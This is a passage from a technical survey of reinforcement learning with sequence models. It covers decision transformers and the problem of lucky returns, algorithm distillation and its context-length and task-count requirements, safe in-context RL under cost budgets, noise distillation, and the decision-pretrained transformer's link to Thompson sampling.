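Lee and colleagues also tested whether the bad games were worth keeping by training smaller networks on either all the data or only the top 10% of episodes from each game. Plain cloning did better with the expert data alone, as one would expect, since a clone copies the bad games too. The decision transformer did better with all the data, and when trained that way it also beat the clone trained on expert data. They think poor play helps because it is more varied and shows the consequences of bad decisions. A model can use that information without copying the play, as long as each episode is labeled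 with its outcome.

This is good evidence that beginners' attempts are useful, but it isn't evidence that their progress is useful, because the context was only four frames long. To adapt the model to five new games, Lee and colleagues trained it further on a million steps from each, so the learning took place in the weights.

### When a high score was luck

A high score is a good label only if good play caused it. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show what happens otherwise with a choice between two gambles and a safe option that always pays 1. The record contains each choice equally often. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time, but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. Among the episodes that ended with a reward of 1, two thirds chose the safe option and one third chose this gamble. A model asked for a reward of 1 copies those proportions, and earns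 on average

$$\tfrac13 \times (-2.5) + \tfrac23 \times 1 \approx -0.17.$$

More data can't help, because the model has learned the proportions correctly. As in the prize and frog examples, the training data pair an action with information the model won't have when it acts. Here, that information is the outcome of a gamble that hasn't happened yet.

Learners' records make this worse in games that involve a lot of chance, because a beginner's lucky episode gets the same label as an ordinary episode from late in training. Luck can also come from the opponent. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a high return may only mean that the opponent played badly. An earlier fix labelled each move with its worst-case return instead, but those labels are accurate only if every move has a predictable result.

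Paster and colleagues' own fix groups episodes by how the agent behaved and labels each episode with its group's average return. An auxiliary network is trained to predict the environment's next state with the group as an input, and that input must not improve its predictions. This requirement stops lucky episodes from forming their own group. On a scale where the best possible policy scores 1, the method raised performance from −0.02 to 1.0 in the gambling task, from 0.8 to 0.99 in Connect Four and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048.

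When outcomes are partly random, imitating only the highest-scoring attempts can favor luck over skill. Russo simulates 100 slot machines, one of which reliably pays about 0.9 while the others average 0.5 but swing between extremes. Imitating only the pulls that paid above a fairly high threshold picks out the reliable machine. If the threshold is too high, it picks out the erratic ones, and performance falls below that of choosing at random. Russo treats training a language model on its own successful answers as the same technique, but this kind of randomness doesn't arise there, because adding a given word to a given text always produces the same new text.

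### When the right score is missing

Even with no luck involved, the record has to contain the score that the user wants. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the model's average return falls short of its target by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2,$$

where $H$ is the episode length, $\epsilon$ is the chance per step that the environment does something unpredictable, and $\alpha$ is the share of recorded episodes that reached the target. In a fully predictable environment the shortfall is zero for any target that occurs in the data at all. But a rare target takes an enormous dataset to learn. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between two branches. The better branch pays 1 for each correct move, but the recorded agent makes correct moves there only one time in ten. The other branch pays half as much, but the agent gets it right half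 the time. Any total that both branches can reach turns up more often on the worse branch, so requesting it sends the model the wrong way. Only totals above $H/2$ identify the better branch, and seeing one takes around $10^{H/2}$ episodes. For 20 steps that is ten billion.

The Dark Room table contains a milder version of this problem. In steps 14 to 16 of the middle episode, the learner happens to take the shortest route from the centre to the goal. In the late episode, it stays on the goal. Joined together, these pieces would make a perfect episode with a return of 18, but that route has a return-to-go of only 3 because the learner took it late and soon wandered off. The highest return the user can request without leaving the data is 16, which reproduces the late episode, including its wrong turn.

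Researchers call joining such pieces stitching. Dynamic programming can do it because it calculates each state's value from the states that can follow it, regardless of which episode they came from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that it did much better than return conditioning at steering a simulated four-legged robot through mazes, where solutions often have to combine parts of several recorded trips. Emmons and colleagues did well on the same family of mazes by giving the model the goal's location instead of a return, which avoids the problem when someone knows what the reward is for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still list dependence on whole trajectories and on near-deterministic environments as weaknesses of return conditioning.

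In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) replace the running target with the best return that any recorded episode achieved from the current state and step. In a small maze, some recorded episodes went from the left to the goal, and others came up from the bottom and missed it. Starting at the bottom, their model followed one of the failed episodes to the crossing point and then switched to a successful one. The model wouldn't find the Dark Room shortcut, because the best return recorded from the centre is 16, from the episode with the wrong turn. Liu, Yang and colleagues also prove that a version that looks several steps ahead can find the best policy the data support.

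The repair raised the decision transformer's total over nine D4RL tasks only from 672.6 to about 688, while a leading method that uses dynamic programming reached 808.2. It helped the two-layer network more, mainly by choosing better targets. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, Liu and colleagues requested returns 70%, 90% and 110% of the way from a random policy's to an expert's. The network's score fell from 15.2 to 9.6 to 5.2 as the requested return rose, presumably because such returns were well beyond a medium-level record. With targets taken from the data, it scored 38.7. Requesting more than the best recorded score can still help, as Chen and colleagues found in Seaquest, but it isn't guaranteed to.

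The multi-game model has this problem too. In a game where recorded returns stop at 40, its formula still gives a target of 100 about 148 times the weight of a target of 40, so a small prediction error can lead it to select an impossible target. Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, found that it gave weight to targets of 60 to 100 in games where no episode had scored that high. They replaced the assumed formula with a per-game count of how often episodes with a given return came from the last 10% of a training run. They also corrected the network's predicted returns where these disagreed with the data. Without any retraining, the average over 39 games rose from 1.35 to 1.73 times human performance. The order of the attempts matters here only for choosing the target, and the model's input is still four frames.

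### Weak chess players and a stronger model

A model can outplay the people it copies even without score labels to pick out the better attempts. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained networks to predict the next move in human chess games from Lichess, using only games between players below a certain rating. The training text gave each game's moves and result, but no ratings or picture of the board. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 played at around 1500, as did models trained on players rated up to 1300.

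They did so only at a low sampling temperature. Temperature controls how random a model's choices are. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move as often as it predicts a human would. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest moves, and near zero the model always plays the likeliest one. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, while the other 60% split evenly among six blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 40% of the time. Near zero, it plays the best move every time, because each blunder has only a 10% probability.

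Zhang and colleagues prove that a model sampled at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best player it learned from if every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, because its average reward is then the average of theirs. At low temperature it picks the players' most common move, in effect a majority vote, and can beat all of them if they make different mistakes. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, as one would expect if the vote mostly removes occasional blunders. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' moves vary less, and they found less variety in the data as the rating limit rose.

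The vote removes mistakes that players don't share, but makes shared ones more frequent. If 60% of beginners fall for the same trap, the model will fall for it every time. Zhang and colleagues say they have evidence only of errors averaging out, not of new abstract reasoning.

This averaging works even if the players never improve. A thousand players stuck at the same rating for life would do just as well, provided they blundered in different ways. The model's hundredth game will also be no better than its first, so it isn't learning in the sense that matters for learning histories. But the same averaging could help a model trained on learning histories, because a low temperature removes the kind of random slips a learner makes. Such a model might therefore outscore its source algorithm by making fewer slips, even if it had learned nothing about how to improve.

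## Does a model trained on whole learning histories improve by itself?

Laskin and colleagues suspected that models such as decision transformers fail to improve between attempts either because their data come from agents that have stopped learning, or because their context is too short to show any learning in the data. Algorithm distillation uses data from agents that are still learning and a context long enough to show their progress. In small worlds with hidden goals, its models improve over repeated attempts while their weights stay fixed, without demonstrations or a target score. Later work on simulated robots has had more mixed results.

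### From learning histories to a model

The method starts from a broad definition of history. At step $t$ it is everything that has happened to the agent so far,

$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, r_0, \dots, o_t, a_t, r_t),$$

where $o$ is an observation (in Dark Room, a pair of coordinates), $a$ an action and $r$ a reward. The sequence runs straight through the ends of episodes. A reinforcement-learning agent doesn't normally look back at this record, but its weights at any moment are a product of it. Its behaviour can therefore be described as a set of action probabilities $P(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, o_t)$, and a sequence model can try to predict them.

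Laskin and colleagues train a fresh agent on each of $N$ tasks until it has mastered that task, and save the full record of every run. They then train a single transformer on all $N$ histories by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{t} \log P_\theta\!\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\right).$$

Training uses the ordinary cloning loss, with the model conditioned on the learner's past. The model gets no return-to-go label and sees each reward only at the step when it arrived.

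A transformer's computation grows with the square of its input length, so complete histories are too long to use. Each training example is instead a random stretch of $c$ steps from a random history. In Dark Room, a stretch of 80 steps covers four episodes and can come from any point in learning, from the learner's early wandering to its final direct walks to the goal. The model eventually trains on every stage of learning, but never on more than a few episodes at once. Laskin and colleagues also hid 30% of the input tokens at random in most of their environments to discourage memorisation. The network had only four layers and 64 numbers per token.

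At test time, the model gets an unfamiliar task and an empty context. Each time it acts, the new observation and reward enter the context. Once the context holds $c$ steps, the oldest drop out as new ones enter. Nothing else changes between episodes, so any improvement must come from the context. If the model predicts slightly better play than its context contains, its next episode will be slightly better, and that episode then enters the context the model uses for the one after.

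### Hidden goals in grids and a water maze

Besides Dark Room, Laskin and colleagues used three harder environments. The first is a 17×17 version of Dark Room that gives a reward only once per episode. In the second, Dark Key-to-Door, the agent starts on a random square of a 9×9 grid and has 50 steps to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, with a reward of 1 for each. Since the key and the door can each be on any of 81 squares, there are 6,561 possible tasks. The third is a three-dimensional water maze, based on a classic experiment in which an animal searches for a hidden platform. The agent sees only small images from its own viewpoint and has to use the coloured patterns on the walls to remember where the platform was.

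The training data for the grid worlds came from 2,000 learning histories of A3C, a reinforcement-learning method that here ran 100 copies of the agent in parallel and pooled what they learned. The maze data came from 4,000 histories of a DQN with 16 parallel copies. Each environment had five models, trained from different random starting points and tested on 20 tasks each, so each result averages 100 runs. Each run lasted 1,000 episodes in the grid worlds and 160 in the maze.

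The models improved in all four environments and in a preliminary experiment with slot machines. In Key-to-Door they played almost optimally, even though their training histories covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 tasks, so most of the test tasks were new. In the 17×17 room, nearly every reward in the training data was 0, but the models still used the rare 1s in their context to find the goal again.

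For comparison, expert distillation used the same network, multi-episode context and loss, but only histories from agents that had finished learning. Its performance stayed flat or got worse in both versions of Dark Room and in the maze. Laskin and colleagues think this is because a new task requires searching, and experts' histories don't contain any. Expert distillation did improve slightly in Key-to-Door, where the agent sometimes starts near the key by chance and can find it without searching.

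This comparison shows that a long context isn't enough by itself. It doesn't show that the training records need to contain progress, because a learner's record is also more varied than an expert's, and variety alone might help. It also doesn't rule out the simple strategy Marks describes, of returning to wherever an earlier episode ended in reward.

Laskin and colleagues also compared algorithm distillation's in-context learning with that of RL², a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning to collect as much reward as it can over several episodes of the same task. RL² could develop its own way of learning over a billion steps of training, whereas algorithm distillation could only imitate saved records. They treated RL²'s final performance as an approximate upper limit. Algorithm distillation matched it in the grid worlds and came within 13% of it in the water maze.

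### How much history has to be in view

If improvement depends on remembering earlier attempts, it should disappear when the context is too short to hold one. Laskin and colleagues found that near-optimal learning needed a context of two to four episodes. The first signs of learning appeared at about one episode, probably because a context of that length still holds most of the previous attempt when a new one starts. They identify the environment as Dark Room in the text but as Dark Key-to-Door in the graph's caption, so four episodes could mean 80 steps or 200. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (Beaussant and Mounsif, 2025) gives the figure as 200 steps, which fits Key-to-Door.

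Some of the source runs lasted 2,000 episodes, so four consecutive episodes from one of them would barely show the agent improving. But they would show where the agent had found a reward, and that may be most of what the model uses.

The training data helps explain the prompting experiment in Dark Room, where the model started with another agent's mediocre episodes in its context. An expert's episodes are all equally good, so a model trained on them learns to predict that the next episode will be like the last, and it continues the mediocre play. In a learning history, the episodes after a mediocre one tend to be better, so a model trained on learning histories improves on the episodes it was given. Prompting also lets the model use a demonstration, which the source algorithm cannot do.

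### Learning faster than the source

The distilled models needed far less experience on a new task than the source algorithms did, partly because the source algorithms shared learning across many copies of an agent. When 100 copies share what they learn, each copy also improves from the experience of the other 99, but its own record contains only its own steps. That record therefore shows an agent improving very quickly from very little experience, and a model trained on it learns to do the same.

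To check whether the advantage remained without parallel copies, Laskin and colleagues trained a single-copy A3C agent on each of 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes. They kept every tenth episode and trained a model on the resulting 200-episode histories. On new tasks, the model learned much faster than the agent that supplied the data. Consecutive episodes in these histories were originally ten episodes apart, so a model that predicts them well has to improve by about ten episodes' worth of learning with each episode.

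Skipping episodes can leave the source agent with private knowledge that the model never sees. If the agent first finds the key in a skipped episode, the next recorded episode shows it heading for the key, but the context doesn't show where the key is. By the formula from Ma and colleagues, an ideal imitator would average over the possible locations, which in practice means picking a plausible one and walking there. This does little harm in Key-to-Door, because a wrong guess earns nothing and the model can try elsewhere. With noisy rewards, the model might treat its own guess as knowledge, as the imitator in the five-armed bandit did.

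Beaussant and Mounsif, who thinned learning histories to between one episode in four and one in ten, warn that large gaps between the remaining episodes make in-context learning unstable. Small gaps increase the computation and may make the model learn more slowly.

The learning curves also don't show how much earlier practice the model's speed required. The single-copy experiment needed about four million episodes, or up to 205 million steps, before the model took its first step on a new task. That much practice is worthwhile only if there are many new tasks to come. The source algorithms also ended up slightly better than the model, but they trained a separate network for each task.

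### How many tasks it takes

Laskin and colleagues varied the number of Key-to-Door tasks in the training data and tested each model for 300 episodes on the same unseen tasks. Models trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks didn't improve. Those trained on 37 to 151 tasks improved somewhat but still performed poorly. The best models were trained on 1,212 or 2,424 tasks. Each task requires training an agent from scratch, so the method takes a lot of training even for a toy world.

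Another problem, which Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) point out in *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, is that the ability to learn in context can appear during training and then fade, and the loss is a poor guide to when this happens. To address this, they built in n-gram heads, a mechanism that transformers otherwise have to learn. An n-gram head finds earlier points in the context where the last few steps were the same as now, and passes on what came next. This is useful to an agent that keeps returning to the same squares.

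In Dark Room, with 1,000 histories from 60 goals, a random search over training settings took a little over 20 tries to find a near-optimal model with n-gram heads, compared with more than 400 for ordinary algorithm distillation. In Key-to-Door, the n-gram version came close to optimal play with 100 training goals and, by Zisman and colleagues' estimate, up to 27 times less data than the original method. But neither version generalised from ten goals in Dark Room.

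Imitation may also be an inefficient way to use the histories. In *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025) kept the transformer but replaced the imitation loss with Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Across their grid-world datasets, the best version scored 28.8% higher than algorithm distillation on unseen tasks. The score measures performance over the whole test, not just at the end. Algorithm distillation also needed several histories per task, from different agents, to do well. So the histories contain useful information that imitation leaves unused, although a model trained with Q-learning is no longer imitating the learner.

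### Remembering more than the window holds

Context length is a much bigger problem for robots, because a single episode may last hundreds of steps. Ma and colleagues' recurrent version keeps recent steps in full and compresses older ones. When the store of recent steps fills up, a second transformer condenses it into a small set of learned tokens, and a gate blends these with the summary of everything before them. Only the last few steps then remain in full. In Dark Room, the model stores up to 25 steps, a little over one episode, alongside a 15-token summary, and keeps the last five steps after each compression.

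The table compares this with the ordinary method. Each step takes three tokens, so a 15-token summary takes as much room as five steps.

| Task | Ordinary context | Recurrent version | Computation per action, relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 80 steps | 25 steps + 15 tokens | 0.19 |
| Key-to-Door | 100 steps | 52 steps + 60 tokens | 0.42 |
| Meta-World robot arm | 400 steps | 80 steps + 60 tokens | 0.07 |
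| Slot machines with a delay | 300 steps | 50 steps + 15 tokens | 0.16 |

The slot-machine task isolates memory best. The source learner pulls arms for 50 steps, takes random actions that earn no reward for another 50, and then pulls arms on the same machines for 50 more. Ma and colleagues trained on 1,000 such tasks and tested on 100 new ones. An ordinary model with a 50-step context lost what it had learned during the interruption and had to explore again. A 300-step context fixed this, but the model did much worse when the interruption lasted 100 or 200 steps, lengths that were not in its training data. The recurrent model did about as well as the source algorithm at both lengths. So the ordinary model could fail even with the information it needed in its context, because that information was in an unfamiliar position.

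The recurrent version also did better than the ordinary one in both grid worlds, and generally matched or beat it on the robot-arm tasks, although it never had a full episode of those stored in detail. Two other methods beat both in Key-to-Door, but they needed the optimal actions or a target return. Ma and colleagues attribute this result to the source agents, which were far from optimal there. The recurrent model takes less computation to run but is harder to train, because the training signal has to pass back through many rounds of compression. On the slot machines it needed about 60,000 updates to reach its best performance, while the ordinary short-context model learned fastest at first but levelled off at a worse result.

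Beaussant and Mounsif replaced the transformer altogether. They used Mamba, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. In its simplest form, the update is

$$h_k = A h_{k-1} + B x_k,$$

where $x_k$ is the latest step, $h_k$ is the summary (not the full history, as above), and $A$ and $B$ are learned. The computation grows in proportion to the length of the history, not its square, so the context could hold an entire thinned learning history.

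They tested this on four simulated robots: an arm reaching for a hidden target (with training data from 70 tasks), an arm pushing an object to an unknown place (35 tasks), a cheetah running at an unknown speed (15 tasks) and a four-legged ant running in an unknown direction (30 tasks). With similar numbers of weights and the same data, Mamba beat the transformer on all four, narrowly for the reaching arm and the cheetah and by more for the pushing arm and the ant. On the ant, the transformer did worse than every other method they tried.

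The best context length depended on the task. The cheetah learned only when the context held the full thinned history, and with anything shorter its performance soon levelled off. The ant also did best with the longest context, but the reaching arm learned faster with a shorter one. The rule of two to four episodes therefore seems to apply only to small grids.

Beaussant and Mounsif also compared their models with two methods that adjust their weights on each new task. Algorithm distillation beat MACAW, which also learns from saved data, on all four robots, and beat MQL, which practises in the environment during training, on two. MACAW, however, had much less data than it was designed for. The results are encouraging for a single consumer graphics card, but each comes from only three training runs and ten test tasks, so the narrow wins don't mean much.

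In all these experiments the task stays the same for the whole test, and more history nearly always helps. Run and Ding therefore argue that good average performance on new tasks doesn't show that a model can adapt when the task changes. If the goal in Dark Room moved after 50 episodes, an ordinary model with a four-episode context would lose all evidence of the old goal within four episodes, but a model with a compressed long-term memory might keep going back to the old goal.

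### Learning without breaking things

A model that learns by trial and error makes its errors after deployment. In Dark Room that costs a few steps, but a robot could damage something. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, give each action a cost as well as a reward, and ask the model to

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G(\tau_k)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[G_c(\tau_k)] \le \delta \ \text{ for every episode } k,$$

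where $G(\tau_k)$ is the return of episode $k$, $G_c(\tau_k)$ is its total cost and $\delta$ is a budget set by the user. The hard part is "for every episode", which includes the first, when the model knows nothing about the task.

Moeini and colleagues built a version of algorithm distillation, Safe AD, that imitates the histories of reinforcement-learning agents trained under a cost limit. It also labels each step with the return and cost still to come, much as a decision transformer would, so that a user can request a particular trade-off. They used Safe AD as a baseline for another of their methods, SCARED, which trains a model by trial and error on many tasks, without imitation, and penalises every episode that exceeds the cost limit. SCARED did better than Safe AD.

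Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that imitation had done badly because of the training histories. These show an agent improving under one fixed limit, but not how to search without using much of the budget or what to do when the budget is small. The earlier Safe AD had learned the task in a dark room with obstacles, but its return on two running robots was below zero in every episode, and it reached the goal only about 5% of the time in a driving task called CarGoal.

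Kwon and colleagues replaced the learning agents with a scripted teacher that first searches and then exploits what it has found. In the dark room, the teacher is more willing to try new moves when more of its budget remains, and it never repeats a move that brought a penalty. After its first reward, it takes the shortest known penalty-free path to the goal. Marks suspected that the original models had learned a similar simple strategy, but here the model is meant to learn it. The teacher uses only information that the model will also have, so its choices don't depend on anything hidden from the model. Kwon and colleagues confirmed this by rerunning the teacher on the logged observations alone, which reproduced every dark-room history.

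With this data, Safe AD reached the goal in 49% of the last CarGoal episodes, and its returns on the running robots became clearly positive. The improvement can't all be attributed to the scripted teacher, because the earlier models had trained on only eight tasks per environment and were tested differently. A cleaner comparison changed only the budgets in the teacher's histories. When the budgets ranged from small to large instead of always being set to the maximum, return in the dark room rose by 0.167, to 0.894, and the average cost per episode fell by about 0.8. Varied budgets also raised Safe AD's return in the other environments, but lowered the cost in only one of them.

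Kwon and colleagues also used the same data to train a decision transformer that accepts cost targets. It almost never found the goal in the dark room, with a return of 0.010. This is limited evidence for algorithm distillation, because the decision transformer used Safe AD's training settings and was not tuned separately. It also reached the goal more often than Safe AD in a simpler driving task, 33% of the time against 17%, though at a higher cost.

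Even with better data, Safe AD went over budget in 12% to 36% of episodes, depending on the environment. Kwon and colleagues therefore added a correction outside the imitation itself. A small extra part of the network predicts the immediate cost $\hat c$ of each action, and the model's action probabilities become

$$\pi_\lambda(a) \propto \pi_\theta(a)\, e^{-\lambda \hat c(a)}.$$

After each episode, a fixed rule raises $\lambda$ if the cost was over budget and lowers it if the cost was under. The trained weights don't change, but this part of the adaptation comes from that rule rather than from anything the model learned from the histories.

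The correction, called A-Lag, had a lower average cost than Safe AD in all five environments, but also a lower return in four of them. In CarGoal, the share of episodes over budget fell from 20.7% to 16.4%, and the success rate fell from 49% to 46%. In the ant environment, the share of episodes over budget fell from 35.6% to 18.4%, but the remaining violations were about twice as large, so the average excess cost per episode hardly changed. Because $\lambda$ starts at zero on every new task, the correction has no effect in the first episode, when the model has no experience of the task to guide it.

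## Which part of a learning history does the work?

A learning history has several features that could explain why a model trained on it improves. It covers many goals, mixes good play with bad, includes the rewards, keeps the episodes in order, and comes from an agent that was really learning. Researchers have tested most of these by building training data without them. In small grid worlds, models can improve even when the data doesn't come from a real learner, and with a different training target, they can also improve when the episodes aren't in order.

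### What a simple shortcut would earn

Sam Marks objects that a Dark Room model only has to return to the square that last gave a reward, and wander if none has. The goal is on average 20/9 columns and 20/9 rows from the centre, so walking there takes an average of 40/9 moves, or about 4.4. That leaves roughly 15.5 rewarded steps out of 20, or 16.5 if the step that lands on the goal is also rewarded. These figures come from calculation rather than from a trained model.

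Once the goal is known, no agent can do better than the shortcut, so a high final score can't distinguish the shortcut from a general learning rule, but how the model searches for the goal could. The 80 squares around the centre divide into four blocks of four by five, each with one corner next to the centre. An agent can snake through a block in exactly 20 steps, so a systematic searcher covers one block per episode and finds any goal within four episodes. A model that wanders at random keeps revisiting the middle of the room and may take a very long time to reach a corner, which is eight moves from the centre.

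In each run, the shortcut's return jumps to its maximum soon after the model first finds the goal. The jump comes early for near goals and late for distant ones, so an average over many goals rises smoothly. Laskin and colleagues' published curves average 100 runs, so their smoothness is not evidence of gradual learning.

Marks also suggests that models trained on experts fail because they never see what to do after a failure, since every episode in an expert's record ends in reward. Marks guesses that such a model picks a goal from its training data and keeps walking there, whether or not it gets a reward. Laskin and colleagues blamed the lack of searching in the experts' records. Random noise would add both failures and searching to an expert's record without adding any learning.

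### Improvement without a learner

Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*. In the grid worlds, they started with a scripted policy that is given the goal and walks straight to it. At each step, a program replaces the policy's action with a random one with probability $\varepsilon$, which starts at 1, falls slightly after every action, and is 0 for the last tenth of the data. The record looks like a learner's, with random wandering at the start and direct walks at the end, but the policy never changes and the rewards have no effect on it. They then trained a transformer on these records as in algorithm distillation.

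The models improved over repeated attempts at new goals in Dark Room, Key-to-Door and a water maze. In the two grid worlds, this improvement didn't require training data from a real learner. The water maze is weaker evidence because its policies came from agents already trained by reinforcement learning.

A model can learn to use rewards from data in which the rewards influenced nothing, because the goal determines both where the rewards appear and where the policy goes. If an earlier episode contains a reward at (6,5), the policy will probably head for (6,5) in the next one, so a model that uses this clue predicts actions better.

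In a harder version, the noise never faded out completely, so even the best play in the data was poor:

| Environment | Average return of the best policy in the data | Model's return |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Key-to-Door | 1.0 | 1.74 |
| Water maze | 0.52 | 0.92 |

Zisman and colleagues set the Dark Room policy to 40% of the best possible performance, which implies a maximum of 15.9, in line with the calculation above. The shortcut could therefore account for a score of 14.08. It can't account for the score of 1.74 in Key-to-Door, where the maximum is 2, because a model that returned only to the square that last gave a reward would, after opening the door once, go back to the door without the key. But a slightly longer rule, to visit the rewarded squares in the order they gave rewards, would be enough to explain that score.

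An exact copy of the noisy policy, noise included, would not have beaten it. The most likely explanation is the one that applied to the chess models, where favouring the most probable move removed mistakes that the players didn't share. If half the actions are picked at random from five options, the policy's own choice has a probability of 0.6 and each of the others 0.1. A model that favours the most likely action will almost always make the right move once it has inferred the goal. This explanation also limits the result, because the "suboptimal" policies in the grid worlds were perfect policies with noise added, and noise averages out. A policy that always made the same wrong turn would be much harder to improve on.

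The method also needs data in which every part of the task succeeds reasonably often. In Key-to-Door, Zisman and colleagues compared policies that reached 50%, 30% and 15% of the maximum return, keeping the amount of data fixed. At 30%, the model still did better than the policy but struggled to find the door. At 15%, the model learned only to collect the key. That policy, with an average return of 0.3 out of 2, had hardly ever reached the door.

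They also varied how fast the noise faded, by spreading the change over 200, 2,000, 4,000 or 10,000 episodes per goal. The model did best at 2,000. They suggest that a fast fade leaves too little exploration in the data, while a slow one makes the improvement too gradual for the model to detect. The second explanation is doubtful. At the best pace, $\varepsilon$ falls by 0.000007 per action, or about 0.001 over four full-length episodes. Even at the fastest pace, it falls by only about 0.01 over the same span. Unless the model's context covers far more than four episodes, the policy's improvement within it is too small to detect at any of these speeds. The model may benefit from training on many levels of noise, rather than from the decline in noise within its context.

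### Optimal answers with the order removed

The decision-pretrained transformer drops the imitation of improvement altogether. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, built each training example from three parts. The first is a context $D$, a set of steps that some agent took in one task, each with its reward. The second is a query state, such as a square in Dark Room, chosen independently of the context. The third is the best action $a^\star$ in that state, which the researchers can supply because they know the goal. Training minimises

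$$-\sum_{j} \log M_\theta(a^\star \mid s_{\text{query}}, D_j),$$

where $M_\theta$ is the model and $D_j$ is the first $j$ steps of the context. The model therefore learns to answer with any amount of information, including very little.

In their main Dark Room experiments, Lee and colleagues took the training contexts from random play, shuffled them, and left out the positional information that normally marks where each item is in a transformer's input. The training data therefore did not show an agent learning, and its order carried no information.

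Their room was 10×10, with 100 steps per episode and a start in the corner. They gave the trained model 100 steps of random play on a new goal. The random play had an average return of 1.1, and the model then scored 61.5. An agent that knew where the goal was would average about 92, but random play can miss the goal entirely, and then the context doesn't show where it is. When the context did include the goal, the model walked straight to it. Marks described this behaviour, and here the model was trained to do something close to it explicitly.

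The model can also start with an empty context and collect its own data. In this setting, it found new goals faster than a model trained by algorithm distillation. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the algorithm-distillation model's context held only one 100-step episode, and Laskin and colleagues had found that near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes.

In another experiment, which addresses order more directly, they trained ordinary reinforcement-learning agents on 80 goals for 1,000 episodes each and used the records to train two models. One model learned to imitate the learning histories. The other took its contexts from the agents' stored experience and its labels from the policies the agents had learned. The second model did better than the first, and about as well as one trained with perfect labels. So a learner's record can be useful even without keeping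 the attempts in order, provided that the labels come from a good policy.

### Why it explores without examples of exploring

The model matched two standard exploration methods over 500 pulls on five-armed slot machines, even though nothing in this training data shows an agent deciding to explore. One of these methods, Thompson sampling, keeps a probability distribution over possible payouts, samples one possibility, and plays the arm that would be best if it were true. Posterior sampling extends this to tasks with many steps.

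*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the trained model as doing this implicitly, in three steps. The model forms a distribution over tasks that fit the context, draws one task from it, and follows the best policy for that task. In symbols, the probability it gives to an action is

$$P(a \mid s, D) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\, \pi^*_\tau(a \mid s),$$

where $\tau$ is a possible task and $\pi^*_\tau$ is its best policy. With little data, many tasks fit, so the probability is spread over several actions and the model tries different things. As evidence accumulates, the distribution narrows and the exploration stops. It depends on sampling actions from the distribution, because a model that always takes the likeliest action can settle on a wrong guess.

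Lee and colleagues prove that the match with posterior sampling is exact if the network fits its training distribution perfectly, the training data cover every situation that can arise, and the actions in the contexts depend only on what the agent had seen, not on private knowledge of the task. For tasks with more than one step, the model must also take into account its earlier moves in the current episode, which the version in their experiments did not do.

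The last condition matters when, for example, two goals are still possible in Dark Room, one at the left edge and one at the right. A model that samples a new goal at every step may go left, then right, then left again. Posterior sampling picks one goal and keeps to it for the whole episode. The theorem's version treats each of the model's moves as if an informed expert had made it, so a step left rules out the goal on the right.

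The same inference trapped the imitator in the five-armed bandit, where the model treated its own arbitrary choice as evidence about the best arm. Here it does no lasting harm because the guess does not carry over past the end of the episode. The moves then join the context, where only their results count as evidence.

Breaking the condition about private knowledge also has a visible effect. When Lee and colleagues mixed an expert's choices into the training contexts for the slot machines, the resulting model was more cautious with new data. It behaved much like a rule that picks the arm with the best worst-case estimate, so it tended to avoid arms with few recorded pulls. That makes sense if frequent pulls usually come from someone who knows the best arm. When private knowledge doesn't influence the choices, the theory predicts that contexts from a random agent and from a learning agent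 produce the same model, as long as both cover the same possible histories.

### What each kind of label teaches

Lin and colleagues put algorithm distillation and the decision-pretrained transformer into one framework. A context algorithm plays and produces the history, and a labelling algorithm supplies the action that the model must predict at each step. The labelling algorithm may see the task $M$ itself, and even the rest of the history. The model sees only the history so far, $h_{t-1}$, and the current state, $s_t$, so the best it can do is average over everything it can't see:

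$$\overline{\mathrm{Alg}}(a \mid h_{t-1}, s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Alg}_{\text{label}}(a \mid h_T, M) \,\big|\, h_{t-1}, s_t\big].$$

The choice of label determines what this average is:

| Label at each step | What the model learns to imitate |
|---|---|
| The action that the source algorithm took | The source algorithm |
| The best action for the task | Thompson sampling |
| An estimate of the best action, based on the whole history | Approximately Thompson sampling, if the estimates vary about as much as the evidence warrants |

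In algorithm distillation (first row), a poor source algorithm produces a poor model no matter how many histories the model is trained on. The decision-pretrained transformer (second row) doesn't need a competent agent to produce its contexts.

The theorem bounds the gap in total expected reward between the trained model and its target. If each reward lies between −1 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap is at most

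$$c\,T^2\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}\,T/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{real}}}\right).$$

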